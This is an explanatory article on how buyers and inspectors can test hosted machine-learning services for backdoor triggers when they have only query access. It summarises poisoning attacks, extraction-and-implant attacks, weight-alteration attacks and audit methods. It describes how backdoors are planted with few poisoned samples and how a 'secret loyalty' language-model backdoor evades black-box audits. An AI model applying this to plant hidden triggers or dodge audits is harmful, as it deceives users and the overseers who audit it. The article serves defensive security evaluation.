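# Evaluating the security of black-box machine learning services against backdoor triggers

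## What a hosted model and a hidden trigger are

A hosted model is a machine learning model that a provider runs on its own computers. Customers send it inputs, such as a photograph or a question, and receive outputs, but they never obtain the model itself. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that stays hidden until an input meets a particular condition, called the trigger, such as containing a certain pattern or phrase. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan". A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read signs normally but report a speed limit whenever a sign has a certain sticker on it. Customers cannot inspect the model for a backdoor, so they have to judge it by its outputs.

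### What the interface returns and what it withholds

Security researchers say that the customer has query access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines this as the ability to submit queries to a model and receive its predictions, which may be labels or confidence scores.

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, can return a hard label or confidence scores. A hard label is just the name of the winning class, such as "stop sign". Confidence scores give a probability for every class, such as 0.91 for stop sign, 0.06 for speed limit and 0.03 for warning sign. If a tester changes a few pixels and the stop sign score falls to 0.84, the tester can see that the change had an effect, and in which direction. The hard label is still "stop sign", so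 a tester who sees only the label learns almost nothing from the query. Some detection methods need the scores: *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) assumes access to probabilities for all classes. *AEVA* (2021) assumes only the final label, together with 40 validation images for each class.

The output of a commercial service can depend on the caller's settings. Amazon's Rekognition Custom Labels, which runs image models that customers have trained on the service, returns each label with a percentage confidence. According to AWS's *Analyzing an image with a trained model*, the service omits labels below a confidence threshold, and the caller has to set the minimum to 0 to receive all of them. A tester who keeps the default may therefore see one label instead of the full list.

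Language models return text, and some interfaces also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to candidates for the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) describes access ranging from the text alone to a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and says that interfaces usually give probabilities for at most 20 tokens. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many providers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that, of the 710 OpenRouter model endpoints that answered a one-character prompt, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities when asked. Among the providers that returned them, Fireworks AI and Azure gave 5 values, xAI gave 8 and the rest gave 20.

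How much that ceiling matters depends on the test. The detector in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), which looks for watermarks in a model's reasoning, uses 40 candidates, twice as many as OpenAI's interface returns. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) scores answers by the probability that a model gives to the verdict "yes". A limit of 20 candidates made practically no difference there, because "yes" and "no" were nearly always among the top candidates.

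Every interface of this kind hides the inside of the model. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) lists gradients, weights and the outputs of hidden layers as unavailable. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and hidden-layer outputs are the intermediate results between the input and the answer. Gradients measure how much the output would change if a given pixel or weight changed slightly. A tester can use them to search for a trigger, but without them has to estimate the same information from many queries. The training data is also unavailable. Dong and colleagues attribute this to privacy, and the closed model to intellectual property. Not having the training data is a particular problem when looking for a backdoor, since the altered examples would be in it.

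### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Training a classifier adjusts its weights until its predictions match the labels on its training examples. Data poisoning exploits this by altering some of the examples. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented what Vassilev and colleagues count as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, adds a small patch to each copy, and gives the copies the target label, which is the label the patch is meant to produce. The attacker then trains the network on the originals and the copies together. Because the copies may have little in common apart from the patch, the network learns to associate the patch with the target label. It still learns the ordinary classes from the untouched images.

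Gu and colleagues started with handwritten digits. In one version the patch was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the ordinary images. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error on ordinary digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an unpoisoned network, and at least 99.91% of the digits with the patch got the intended wrong label. In a variant that made the network label each digit as the next one up, they found filters in the network's first layer that responded to the patch, a check that the customer of a hosted model can't make.

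Dong and colleagues write the stamping of an image as a formula:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the original image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and x' is the stamped image. The mask m has one entry per pixel, which is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 everywhere else. The pattern p holds the trigger's pixel values. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel, so x' matches p where m is 1 and x where m is 0. For example, if a row of four pixels has x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4), m = (0, 0, 1, 1) and p = (0, 0, 1.0, 0.9), then x' = (0.2, 0.5, 1.0, 0.9). The mask sets the trigger's position and size, and the pattern sets its appearance. A 4-by-4 sticker on a 32-by-32 image has a mask with 16 ones among 1,024 entries, or 1.6% of the picture.

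During training, the attacker uses the formula to create poisoned images and changes their labels to the target label. Once the model is in service, the attacker uses the same formula to create the inputs that set off the backdoor.

If the mask can also take values between 0 and 1, the same formula blends a faint pattern into the picture. Other triggers do not fit the formula. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, include photo filters that restyle the whole image and "partial" backdoors, which respond to the trigger only on inputs from one class. Vassilev and colleagues mention sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition, and characters, words or sentences as triggers for text. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) separates dirty-label attacks, which change the labels of poisoned examples, from clean-label attacks, which keep every label correct, so a person checking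 the data would see no mismatch.

### Why an ordinary acceptance test passes the model

Gu and colleagues describe a careful buyer who keeps back labelled examples that the trainer has never seen, measures the model's accuracy on them, and accepts the model if the accuracy reaches an agreed minimum.

Suppose a city tests a road-sign classifier in this way, using 1,000 photographs, 200 of speed-limit signs and 800 of other signs, and requires 92% accuracy. An attacker has poisoned the classifier so that it answers "speed limit" when a sign has a yellow sticker. All figures in this example, including those in the table, are invented.

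| Measure (invented figures) | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy: ordinary signs that the model reads correctly | 934 of 1,000 (93.4%) | 931 of 1,000 (93.1%) |
| Attack success rate: stamped signs of other classes that the model reads as "speed limit" | 8 of 800 (1%) | 784 of 800 (98%) |

The acceptance test measures only clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. The poisoned classifier scores 93.1%, above the required 92%, and goes into service. Poisoning lowered its accuracy by 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.8 points for a test this size. The city could not calculate this loss anyway, because it has never seen the unpoisoned version.

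A few stickers in the test set would not have helped much. If ten of the 1,000 photographs had carried the yellow sticker, the accuracy would have been about 92.2%, still a pass, and the ten mistakes would have been hard to pick out from about seventy ordinary ones.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs, taken from classes other than the target, that receive the target label. Measuring it requires the trigger, which the city does not have. Inputs from the target class are excluded because the target label is correct for them. If the target label is "speed limit" and the 200 speed-limit signs were counted, the unpoisoned classifier would appear to have an ASR of almost 20% just by reading 190 of them correctly.

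The measured results for road signs look much like the invented ones. Gu and colleagues trained a sign detector on 8,612 US traffic images and poisoned copies of it with three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note:

| Trigger | Average clean accuracy | Stamped stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned detector) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
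| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was the yellow square and to 76.3% when it was the bomb, drops that are not visible in the averages. A buyer who checked each class separately might have questioned the 76.3%, but without an unpoisoned detector for comparison could have taken it for an ordinary weakness. The attack also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the poisoned detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

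### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The alteration can also be visible, such as a sticker. The attacker computes it for an existing model, without changing the model.

Gu and colleagues compare their attack with one by Evtimov and colleagues, who computed sticker patterns that made an honestly trained network misread stop signs. That attacker has to use whatever pattern the computation yields, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the pattern first, perhaps one as unremarkable as a yellow square, and then trains the network to respond to it. This takes more access. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Because the network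 learns the trigger during training, the trigger is also tied to the poisoned model. In the invented example, the model labels 98% of signs with the yellow sticker "speed limit" after poisoning and 1% before it.

Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples "bugs in non-malicious models". They expect backdoors to persist even if adversarial examples are eliminated, because neural networks are supposed to pick out properties of an input and treat them specially. Backdoors and adversarial examples can be hard to tell apart through an interface. Researchers have found universal perturbations, single alterations that cause an untampered model to misclassify many different images. A tester who discovers a patch that sends most signs to one label has found a real weakness, but has not yet shown that anyone put it there, because clean models can have such patches too.

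### Detecting a bad model and detecting a bad input

Model-level detection checks whether the model as a whole has a backdoor, and the city would want this check done before signing the contract. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) describes a model-level method that queries a suspect classifier for its confidence scores and uses a small set of clean images. *AEVA* checks the model and also aims to identify the backdoor's target label. Input-level detection checks each input for a trigger while the service is running. *BaDExpert* (2023) works at this level. One of its rules scores each image by the confidence of an additional network, which tends to be higher for triggered images than for clean ones.

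Both kinds of detector raise false alarms. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models or inputs that a detector wrongly flags. If the city tested a model-level detector on 100 clean road-sign classifiers and it flagged five, the FPR would be 5%. An input-level detector with the same FPR would raise 500 false alarms a day on a camera network that photographed 10,000 clean signs in that time.

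Most detectors compute a score for each case and flag it as suspicious if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean cases. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores separate backdoored cases from clean ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

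Suppose, again with invented figures, that a detector gives three backdoored road-sign classifiers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored classifier scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean classifier, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches two of the three backdoored classifiers and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones, an FPR of 33%. At 0.65 it catches the same two and flags no clean ones, but the AUROC is still 0.89 because it doesn't depend on the threshold. *BaDExpert* reports an AUROC of 96.76% for the scoring rule described above, on small photographs with a blended trigger. This means a triggered image outscored a clean one in about 97 of 100 random pairs, but an operator would also need the FPR at a stated threshold to know how many false alarms to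 expect.

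## Stating who attacks, who tests and what each can see

A threat model describes the attacker that a test should catch, including who they are, what they can change and what they know. For a hosted model, it also has to describe the tester, because a backdoor that is easy to find with the weights may be very hard to find through an interface that returns one label. In Dong and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is a vendor who poisons part of the training data, and the tester can only send queries and read the scores.

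A city buying a road-sign classifier might worry about the company selling it, a photographer who supplied training images, or a stranger who might put a sticker on a sign. Each can do different things, so a test that exposes one may miss another.

### Attackers who supply the model

A dishonest vendor has the most freedom. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) present a detector for models that a developer gets from an untrusted third party. They assume the attacker controls the architecture, the weights and all of the training, and can plant the backdoor by any method, not just by poisoning data. Vassilev and colleagues also describe architectural backdoors, in which the attacker alters the network's structure, a change that even a complete check of the training data would miss.

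In *DeBackdoor*'s threat model, the attacker also sends the buyer a few clean samples for checking the model. The buyer should be wary of these because, if they include no stop signs, they cannot reveal a partial backdoor that works only on stop signs. The buyer can avoid this problem by collecting samples independently.

A second kind of supplier republishes a model that someone else made. Li and colleagues describe attackers who put a backdoored model on a public repository and wait for others to download it. An attacker who retrains an existing clean model needs only a small set of clean data, rather than the full dataset needed to train a backdoored model from scratch. The attacker can do this even if the original cannot be downloaded. In an attack called B3, the attacker copies a hosted model by querying it, plants a backdoor in the copy and offers it to others.

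The customer of a hosted service may never learn that the provider started from a downloaded model. Further training by the provider is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor from that model, since Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) and additional safety training.

### Attackers who supply data

Other attackers only get examples into the model's training data. For example, Vassilev and colleagues explain that some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace what is on them.

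They also list three real incidents, involving Google's Gmail spam filter, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which Microsoft took down in 2016 after less than 24 hours. In each case the attackers made their samples after the system was released and relied on it continuing to learn from new data. None of the three accounts mentions a hidden trigger, so they are evidence that outsiders can influence training, but not that anyone has planted a backdoor this way. They do show why a tester should ask whether the model is still learning, since a test result applies only to the version tested.

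Earlier research on language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make a model produce gibberish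 after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, but the effect was similar. For the larger model, 0.1% of the training text would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length. A threat model therefore shouldn't rule out data poisoning just because nobody could control 0.1% of the web. It is better to state the attacker's power as a number of documents.

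The finding also held for a second behaviour, switching from English to German, which the researchers added to a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. The attack success rate fell slowly when they continued training the model on clean text only.

Another possible attacker is a customer who supplies fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with downloadable weights, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned ones. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only by uploading data through OpenAI's interface. The victims are the people who use the fine-tuned model, for instance in a product the customer sells. The customer may also be innocent. Companies often buy fine-tuning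 data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate those contractors.

The figure of 250 comes from experiments that did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. The experiments also used a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and subtler behaviour may take more examples. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. In one set of runs, they showed the model poisoned examples about 48,000 times, a number fixed in advance, and the behaviour appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to trigger it. A comparison backdoor with a fixed trigger reached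 nearly 100% in fewer than 1,000 samples. The two papers attacked different stages of training, so their counts are not directly comparable, but the contrast within Lamerton and Roger's own experiments is a good reason not to apply the figure of 250 to every kind of backdoor.

### Attackers who only send inputs

An attacker who can only send queries cannot plant a backdoor, because queries do not change the model's weights. If the provider trains on customers' queries, this attacker counts as a data poisoner. A query-only attacker can still copy the model, search for adversarial examples, or use a trigger that someone else has planted.

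The threat model should therefore name the person who plants the backdoor and the person who triggers it separately. They may be the same person, or a vendor may plant the backdoor and sell the trigger to others. Triggering it may not require an account with the service. For example, anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign, and the city's own camera then sends the picture to the service. Text services have a similar weakness when they read web pages or documents while answering. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker's ability to alter such material "resource control".

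### Who runs the test

A customer has the access its subscription provides and usually some data of its own. Dong and colleagues give governments, hospitals and banks as examples, and argue that such customers often lack the resources or knowledge to look for backdoors. They recommend a third-party inspector, who in their account would also be limited to queries for privacy reasons. Hiring one therefore adds skill and computing power but not access.

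A tester's computing power can limit which methods are available. The developer in *DeBackdoor* has one copy of the model, cannot train others, and must finish testing before the system goes into use. An inspector with the same interface but ample computing power could train reference models and compare the suspect model with them.

A regulator's access depends on the law it works under. It may be able to demand training records or weights that no customer would see, or it may have only an ordinary account. The threat model should include the access the regulator actually has. If the provider is the suspect and knows which queries come from a regulator's or inspector's test, it can answer them with a clean model. Customers mostly avoid this problem, and testing through an ordinary customer account makes the substitution harder.

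The provider can see the weights, the training data and the logs. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how concerning sampled training conversations were. It picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up about 3% of the data, although its precision fell as they became rarer. An outside tester can't run that check without the data. The provider's own test is very useful when the feared attacker is a data poisoner, but of very little use when it is the provider itself. A provider that resells someone else's hosted model can see no more than a customer can.

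### Levels of access and data

For a classifier, weights give a tester the most access, followed by confidence scores and then hard labels. For a language model, the order is weights, text with token probabilities, and then text alone. A detector's stated access requirement is a minimum, because a tester with more access can discard the extra information. For example, a tester who receives confidence scores can run a method designed for hard labels by keeping only the top class.

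Text access to a model can allow different kinds of tests. Vassilev and colleagues note that interfaces differ in how much control they give over the output, such as its randomness. Lamerton and Roger's audits included prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. They also gave the model text without the usual chat format. They class both as black-box techniques, but a service that accepts only ordinary user messages allows neither.

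A tester may work with clean samples, synthetic samples or no sample data. A method may need only a handful of clean samples or a fixed number for every class. *AEVA* uses 40 images per class, which would come to 1,720 for a classifier that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. A tester without clean samples may be able to make synthetic ones, for instance by altering random images until the model puts them in the desired classes. Dong and colleagues tested their detector, B3D, with both kinds of sample on three image datasets, and its accuracy with synthetic samples was within half a percentage point of its accuracy with clean ones. Some methods use no sample data.

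The table places the main methods on both scales. BProm is the method from *Prompting the Unseen*.

| Method | Purpose | Access to the hosted model | Data | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | Attack | Queries to the original; full control of the copy | Substitute data, none of the original training data | Computing power to train the copy |
| B3D (Dong and colleagues) | Detection | Confidence scores | Clean or synthetic samples | None |
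| *AEVA* | Detection | Hard labels | 40 clean images per class | None |
| BProm | Detection | Confidence scores | A small set of clean images | Reference models |
| DeBackdoor (Popovic and colleagues) | Detection | Confidence scores | A few clean samples | A list of trigger types to search |
| Language-model audits (Lamerton and Roger) | Detection | Text, with prefilling for some techniques | No samples; prompts written for the audit | Possibly hints about the hidden behaviour |

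The hints in the last row can greatly affect what an audit finds. Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors five levels of knowledge. At the first level, auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, they knew that a model can be secretly loyal to someone. The third added the condition that activates the loyalty, the fourth instead added the name of the person the model favours, and the fifth added both. Using fixed sets of prompts, the auditors found nothing at the first three levels and occasionally succeeded at the fourth. A threat model for an audit should therefore record what the tester already suspects, because a method that works only when the tester already knows part of the answer is of little use for routine checks.

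### What "black-box attack" means

Papers use the phrase "black-box attack" in at least three ways. In one, the attacker cannot see the model but can influence its training data. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attacker, who contributes two groups of images to a training set. Images in the first group carry the trigger and the target label, while those in the second carry the trigger and their correct labels, which cancels the effect of the first. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the second group, perhaps citing the right to be forgotten in European data protection law. When the provider removes the influence of those images from the model, the backdoor emerges. For triggers like those in BadNets, the first group was at most 1% of the original training set and the second at most 2%.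 The model would have passed a test before the deletion, so the threat model should specify whether people can have their data removed.

Li and colleagues use "black-box" for attackers who have access to neither the training data nor the training process, and who tamper with software instead. In one of their examples, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add malicious code to a library that other people use to train models. The code creates poisoned examples during training and rewards the model for giving the answers the attacker wants. The model learns the backdoor during the victim's own training run, and the data never leaves the victim's premises. Li and colleagues also count an attack in which malware rewrites a model's weights in memory. The attacker must know the model's architecture, but they still call the attack black-box because the attacker can work out the architecture from a snapshot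 of the system.

In the third and narrowest meaning, the attacker can only send queries. Vassilev and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who has minimal or no knowledge of the system and might have query access. Their examples include evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples against a finished model.

Different papers can put the same attack in different categories. In a 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker adds as few as five poisoned samples to a training set of 600,000 images without access to the victim's system. Li and colleagues call this grey-box, meaning partial access, while Zhang and colleagues call an attacker in much the same position black-box.

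Success rates from papers with "black-box" in the title therefore can't be ranked together. Suppose three such papers each report an attack success rate of 95% (an invented figure). In the first, the attacker contributed 1% of the images. In the second, the attacker rewrote the training code, so the city can't use the result to assess the risk from its photographer. In the third, the attacker only sent queries, so the paper probably measured adversarial examples on an untampered model, not a backdoor. The defence against the first attack is checking data, against the second reviewing code, and against the third making the model more robust.

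Comparisons between detectors have the same problem in a milder form. Popovic and colleagues compare their detector, DeBackdoor, with AEVA and B3D in one black-box setting and report that DeBackdoor performs best. They attribute part of its lead to a smooth search score calculated from class probabilities. When they made the score behave more like a plain count of successes, the AUROC dropped. A tester who receives only hard labels cannot calculate the smooth score, so the comparison does not show that DeBackdoor would beat AEVA in the hard-label setting for which AEVA was designed.

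The clearest dispute over the term "black-box" concerns DeepInspect, a detector that Chen and colleagues described that way in 2019. It trains a second network to generate possible triggers for the suspect model. Dong and colleagues object that "black-box" there means only that the tester has no clean dataset, and that the method still needs the suspect model's gradients. *AEVA* likewise argues that the method is not strictly black-box, because training the generator requires the model's parameters.

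DeepInspect needs the model's weights but no clean data, while B3D needs confidence scores and either clean or synthetic samples, so neither method requires less of both model access and data. A customer of a hosted service can't use DeepInspect because the interface returns no gradients. A company that has downloaded a model without its training data could still use it.

### Matching the roles to NIST's taxonomy

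A threat model is easier to compare with others if it uses the terms of the NIST taxonomy. For systems that classify or predict, the taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists six attacker capabilities: training data control, model control, testing data control, source code control, query access and label limit. Label limit is actually a restriction, which applies to clean-label attackers. For generative systems, the taxonomy lists four capabilities: training data control, query access, resource control and model control.

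| Attacker | NIST capabilities | NIST attack class |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest vendor | Model, training data and source code control | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.021, .023) or model poisoning (NISTAML.011, .026) |
| Republisher of a copied model | Query access to make the copy, then model control | Model extraction, then supply-chain model poisoning (NISTAML.051) |
| Poisoner of collected data | Training data control, sometimes with label limit | Backdoor poisoning |
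| Customer who supplies fine-tuning data | Model control through the fine-tuning interface | Model poisoning |
| Sender of queries | Query access; testing data control when using a trigger | Model extraction or black-box evasion |

The choice in the fourth row is open to question. Vassilev and colleagues give public fine-tuning interfaces as an example of model control because their users can change the model's parameters. But the customer in Souly and colleagues' experiment uploaded only data, which looks more like training data control, so it is safest to record both the NIST term and what the customer can actually do. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on page x, which is part of the index of attack types, so identifiers are better copied from the sections on each attack rather than from the index.

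The taxonomy's terms for what attackers know also suit testers. White-box means full knowledge of the system, black-box means little or none, and gray-box covers everything between. Vassilev and colleagues class adaptive attackers, who know which defences are in place, as white-box. A vendor who has read the paper describing a detector is adaptive in this sense, even if the customer keeps the test date secret.

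### A template

The left column can be reused for any hosted model. The right column contains invented answers that describe the city's worry about its photographer.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Which model and version does the test cover, and can later training or deletion requests change it? | Road-sign classifier, version 3; the vendor retrains it twice a year |
| Who might plant the backdoor? | A photographer who supplied training images |
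| What can this attacker change, and how much of it? | Up to 300 images and their labels; no code or weights |
| What does the attacker know about the model and the test? | Nothing about the model; may have read papers on detectors |
| What would the trigger look like, and what would it do? | A sticker that turns any sign into "speed limit" |
| Who could set it off, and how? | Anyone who can reach a road sign |
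| Who runs the test, and does the provider know? | An inspector hired by the city, through an ordinary customer account |
| What does the interface return, and how many queries are allowed? | Confidence scores for every class; 200,000 queries |
| What data does the tester have, and where did it come from? | 40 clean images per class, photographed by city staff |
| What else does the tester have? | Computing power for 20 reference models; no hints about the trigger |
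| What are the NIST terms? | Training data control and testing data control; backdoor poisoning |
| Which attackers does the test leave out? | A dishonest vendor; anyone who tampers with the training code |

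## Testing attacks that need no training data

The attack by Gu and colleagues needs the original training images to keep the network accurate on ordinary inputs, and many attackers don't have them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, explain that a network fine-tuned only on the attacker's own images tends to give every image the label the attacker wants. Such a model would fail even a basic acceptance test.

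An attacker can get around the missing data in several ways, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What changes | Comparison a fair test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a service | Queries and computing power | The copy only | The copy before planting, and the original service |
| Altering weights | The weights and some substitute data | The altered model | The same model before the alteration |
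| Contributing samples | A way to submit training data | The provider's model | A model trained without those samples |
| Sending queries | Queries and labelled examples for the attacker's own task | Nothing | The same inputs without the attacker's changes |

Most of the attacks described here date from 2018 to 2024, and researchers tested them on image classifiers. Their success rates on those models don't predict how well they would work on current ones. More recent work includes Souly and colleagues' 2025 experiments on the number of poisoned samples and a 2026 attack that uses only queries.

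### Copying a service and planting a backdoor in the copy

Model extraction means training a copy of a hosted model on its answers to queries. Earlier methods used large numbers of real images as queries. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) needs no real images because it trains a second network, called a generator, to make artificial ones. The hosted model labels each image, and the copy learns to give the same label. The generator learns to make images that the copy and the hosted model label differently, because the copy learns most from those.

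Zhou and colleagues write d for the distance between the service's answer and the copy's answer to the same image. Training adjusts the copy to make d smaller, and adjusts the generator to make this quantity smaller:

e^(−d) + 0.2·C

The first term is 1 when the two answers match exactly and about 0.14 when d is 2, so the generator does better by finding images that the copy gets wrong. C is a penalty for images of the wrong class. The generator has a separate branch for each class. For example, C is high if the copy classifies an image from the "seven" branch as another digit. Without this penalty, the generator might produce only a few kinds of image, and the copy would learn little about the other classes.

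Zhou and colleagues tested their copies of a handwritten-digit classifier by computing adversarial examples on each copy and sending them to the original. With one standard method, the original was fooled by 96.4% of the examples from a copy trained on confidence scores, 64.6% from a copy trained on hard labels, and 85.7% from a comparison network trained on the original training data. In this test, seeing the scores helped the attacker more than having the data. The researchers altered only images that the original had classified correctly, so its ordinary mistakes did not inflate the results. They also attacked a digit classifier running on Microsoft Azure, which misclassified 98.35% of their examples.

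These figures are limited evidence about copying. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker query freely and trained each copy until it stopped improving, so the results do not show what an attacker could do with a fixed budget. The figures also measure how well adversarial examples carry over from the copy to the original, which differs from how often the two models agree on ordinary images.

*B3* (2023) uses extraction to deliver a backdoor. The attacker is a malicious model provider who wants to offer a model trained on rare data, because such models attract users, but has neither the data nor the model. The attack has three stages:

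1. Extraction: the attacker builds a set of queries designed to copy the hosted model on a limited budget, and trains a copy on the answers.
2. Trigger generation: the attacker finds the neuron in the copy with the greatest effect on the target label, and designs a trigger that works through that neuron.
3. Implantation: the attacker trains the copy to give the target label to inputs with the trigger while still handling ordinary inputs correctly.

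The attack was tested on simulated models and on a commercial interface of Alibaba Cloud. The reported attack success rate (ASR) was high, as was accuracy on ordinary inputs. The backdoor also reportedly withstood a detector called Neural Cleanse and pruning, a defence that removes neurons.

In the Alibaba Cloud test, the backdoor was in the attacker's copy of the model, not in Alibaba's service. The attacker only sent queries to the service, which did not change its weights. A city would be exposed to this backdoor if it downloaded the copy or bought access to it from a reseller, but not if it used the original road-sign service. A report on such an attack should state which model contains the backdoor.

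The test should start by measuring fidelity, the share of inputs to which the copy and the original give the same label. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original service labels 934 of 1,000 road signs correctly and a copy labels 905 correctly. Both label 870 signs correctly and give the same wrong label to another 12, so the fidelity is 882 out of 1,000, or 88.2%. Their labels differ on 11.8% of the signs, even though their accuracies differ by only 2.9 percentage points.

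Copying the model and planting the backdoor can each reduce accuracy, so the tester should measure their effects separately. If the copy classifies 899 signs correctly after the attacker plants the backdoor, its accuracy is 3.5 points below the original's, with 2.9 points lost to copying and 0.6 to the backdoor. A paper that compared the copy only with its backdoored version would make the attack look harder to notice than it is, because a customer who knows the original's accuracy would see the whole 3.5-point loss.

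As a control, the tester should also measure the ASR on the clean copy before planting the backdoor. A trigger that works through an influential neuron may already push some images towards the target label, and this measurement shows how much the planting adds. If the original service's terms allow it, the tester should try the stamped images there too. Zhou and colleagues showed that alterations computed on a copy can fool the original, so the trigger may have some effect on the service, but that would be an adversarial weakness rather than a backdoor.

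### Altering a model's weights with substitute data

An attacker who has the model's weights, such as a republisher or an insider at a model repository, does not need to copy the model by querying it. An attack made this way affects customers of a hosted service if the provider built the service on the altered model.

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu and colleagues, 2018) used the network itself as a source of data. According to *DBIA* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2021), the attacker computes one artificial image for each class by working backwards from the network's answers, computes a trigger in a similar way, and then retrains the whole network on the artificial images, including some with the trigger.

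This becomes slow when there are many classes. If retraining all the weights takes time m, computing one image takes time n, and the network has l classes, the total time is m + (l + 1)·n, where the extra image is the trigger. Lv and colleagues ran the attack on DeiT, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, and it took 83,247 seconds, or about 23 hours, on one graphics card. Their own attack, DBIA, took 166 seconds.

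DBIA is faster because it uses existing images from other datasets and retrains only a few neurons. It works on transformers, which calculate how much attention to give each part of an input. The attacker designs a trigger that draws the network's attention away from the rest of the picture, so that unsuitable background images do less harm during training. They stamp the trigger on 2,000 substitute images, give them all the target label, and retrain no more than 6% of the weights, limiting how much each can change.

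Lv and colleagues tested three transformers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and CIFAR-10, which has ten. The substitute images for ImageNet came from CIFAR-10, and those for CIFAR-10 came from classes in a third dataset that are absent from CIFAR-10.

| Task and model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before the attack | ASR on substitute images | ASR on the task's own images |
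|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT | 80.90% | 78.75% | 0.05% | 99.98% | 79.25% |
| ImageNet, DeiT | 82.72% | 81.57% | 0.08% | 100.00% | 97.38% |
| ImageNet, Swin | 82.36% | 81.10% | 0.08% | 99.15% | 98.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 99.35% | 96.64% | 9.70% | 100.00% | 99.94% |
| CIFAR-10, DeiT | 97.82% | 96.12% | 7.32% | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10, Swin | 98.40% | 95.52% | 9.70% | 99.06% | 73.37% |

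Only the last column matters to a victim, because the deployed model will receive road signs or faces, not the attacker's substitute images. For both the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tasks, Lv and colleagues stopped training once the ASR on substitute images passed 99%, so the high figures in the fifth column mostly reflect that cut-off. For Swin on CIFAR-10, the ASR was almost 26 points lower on real task images than on substitute images.

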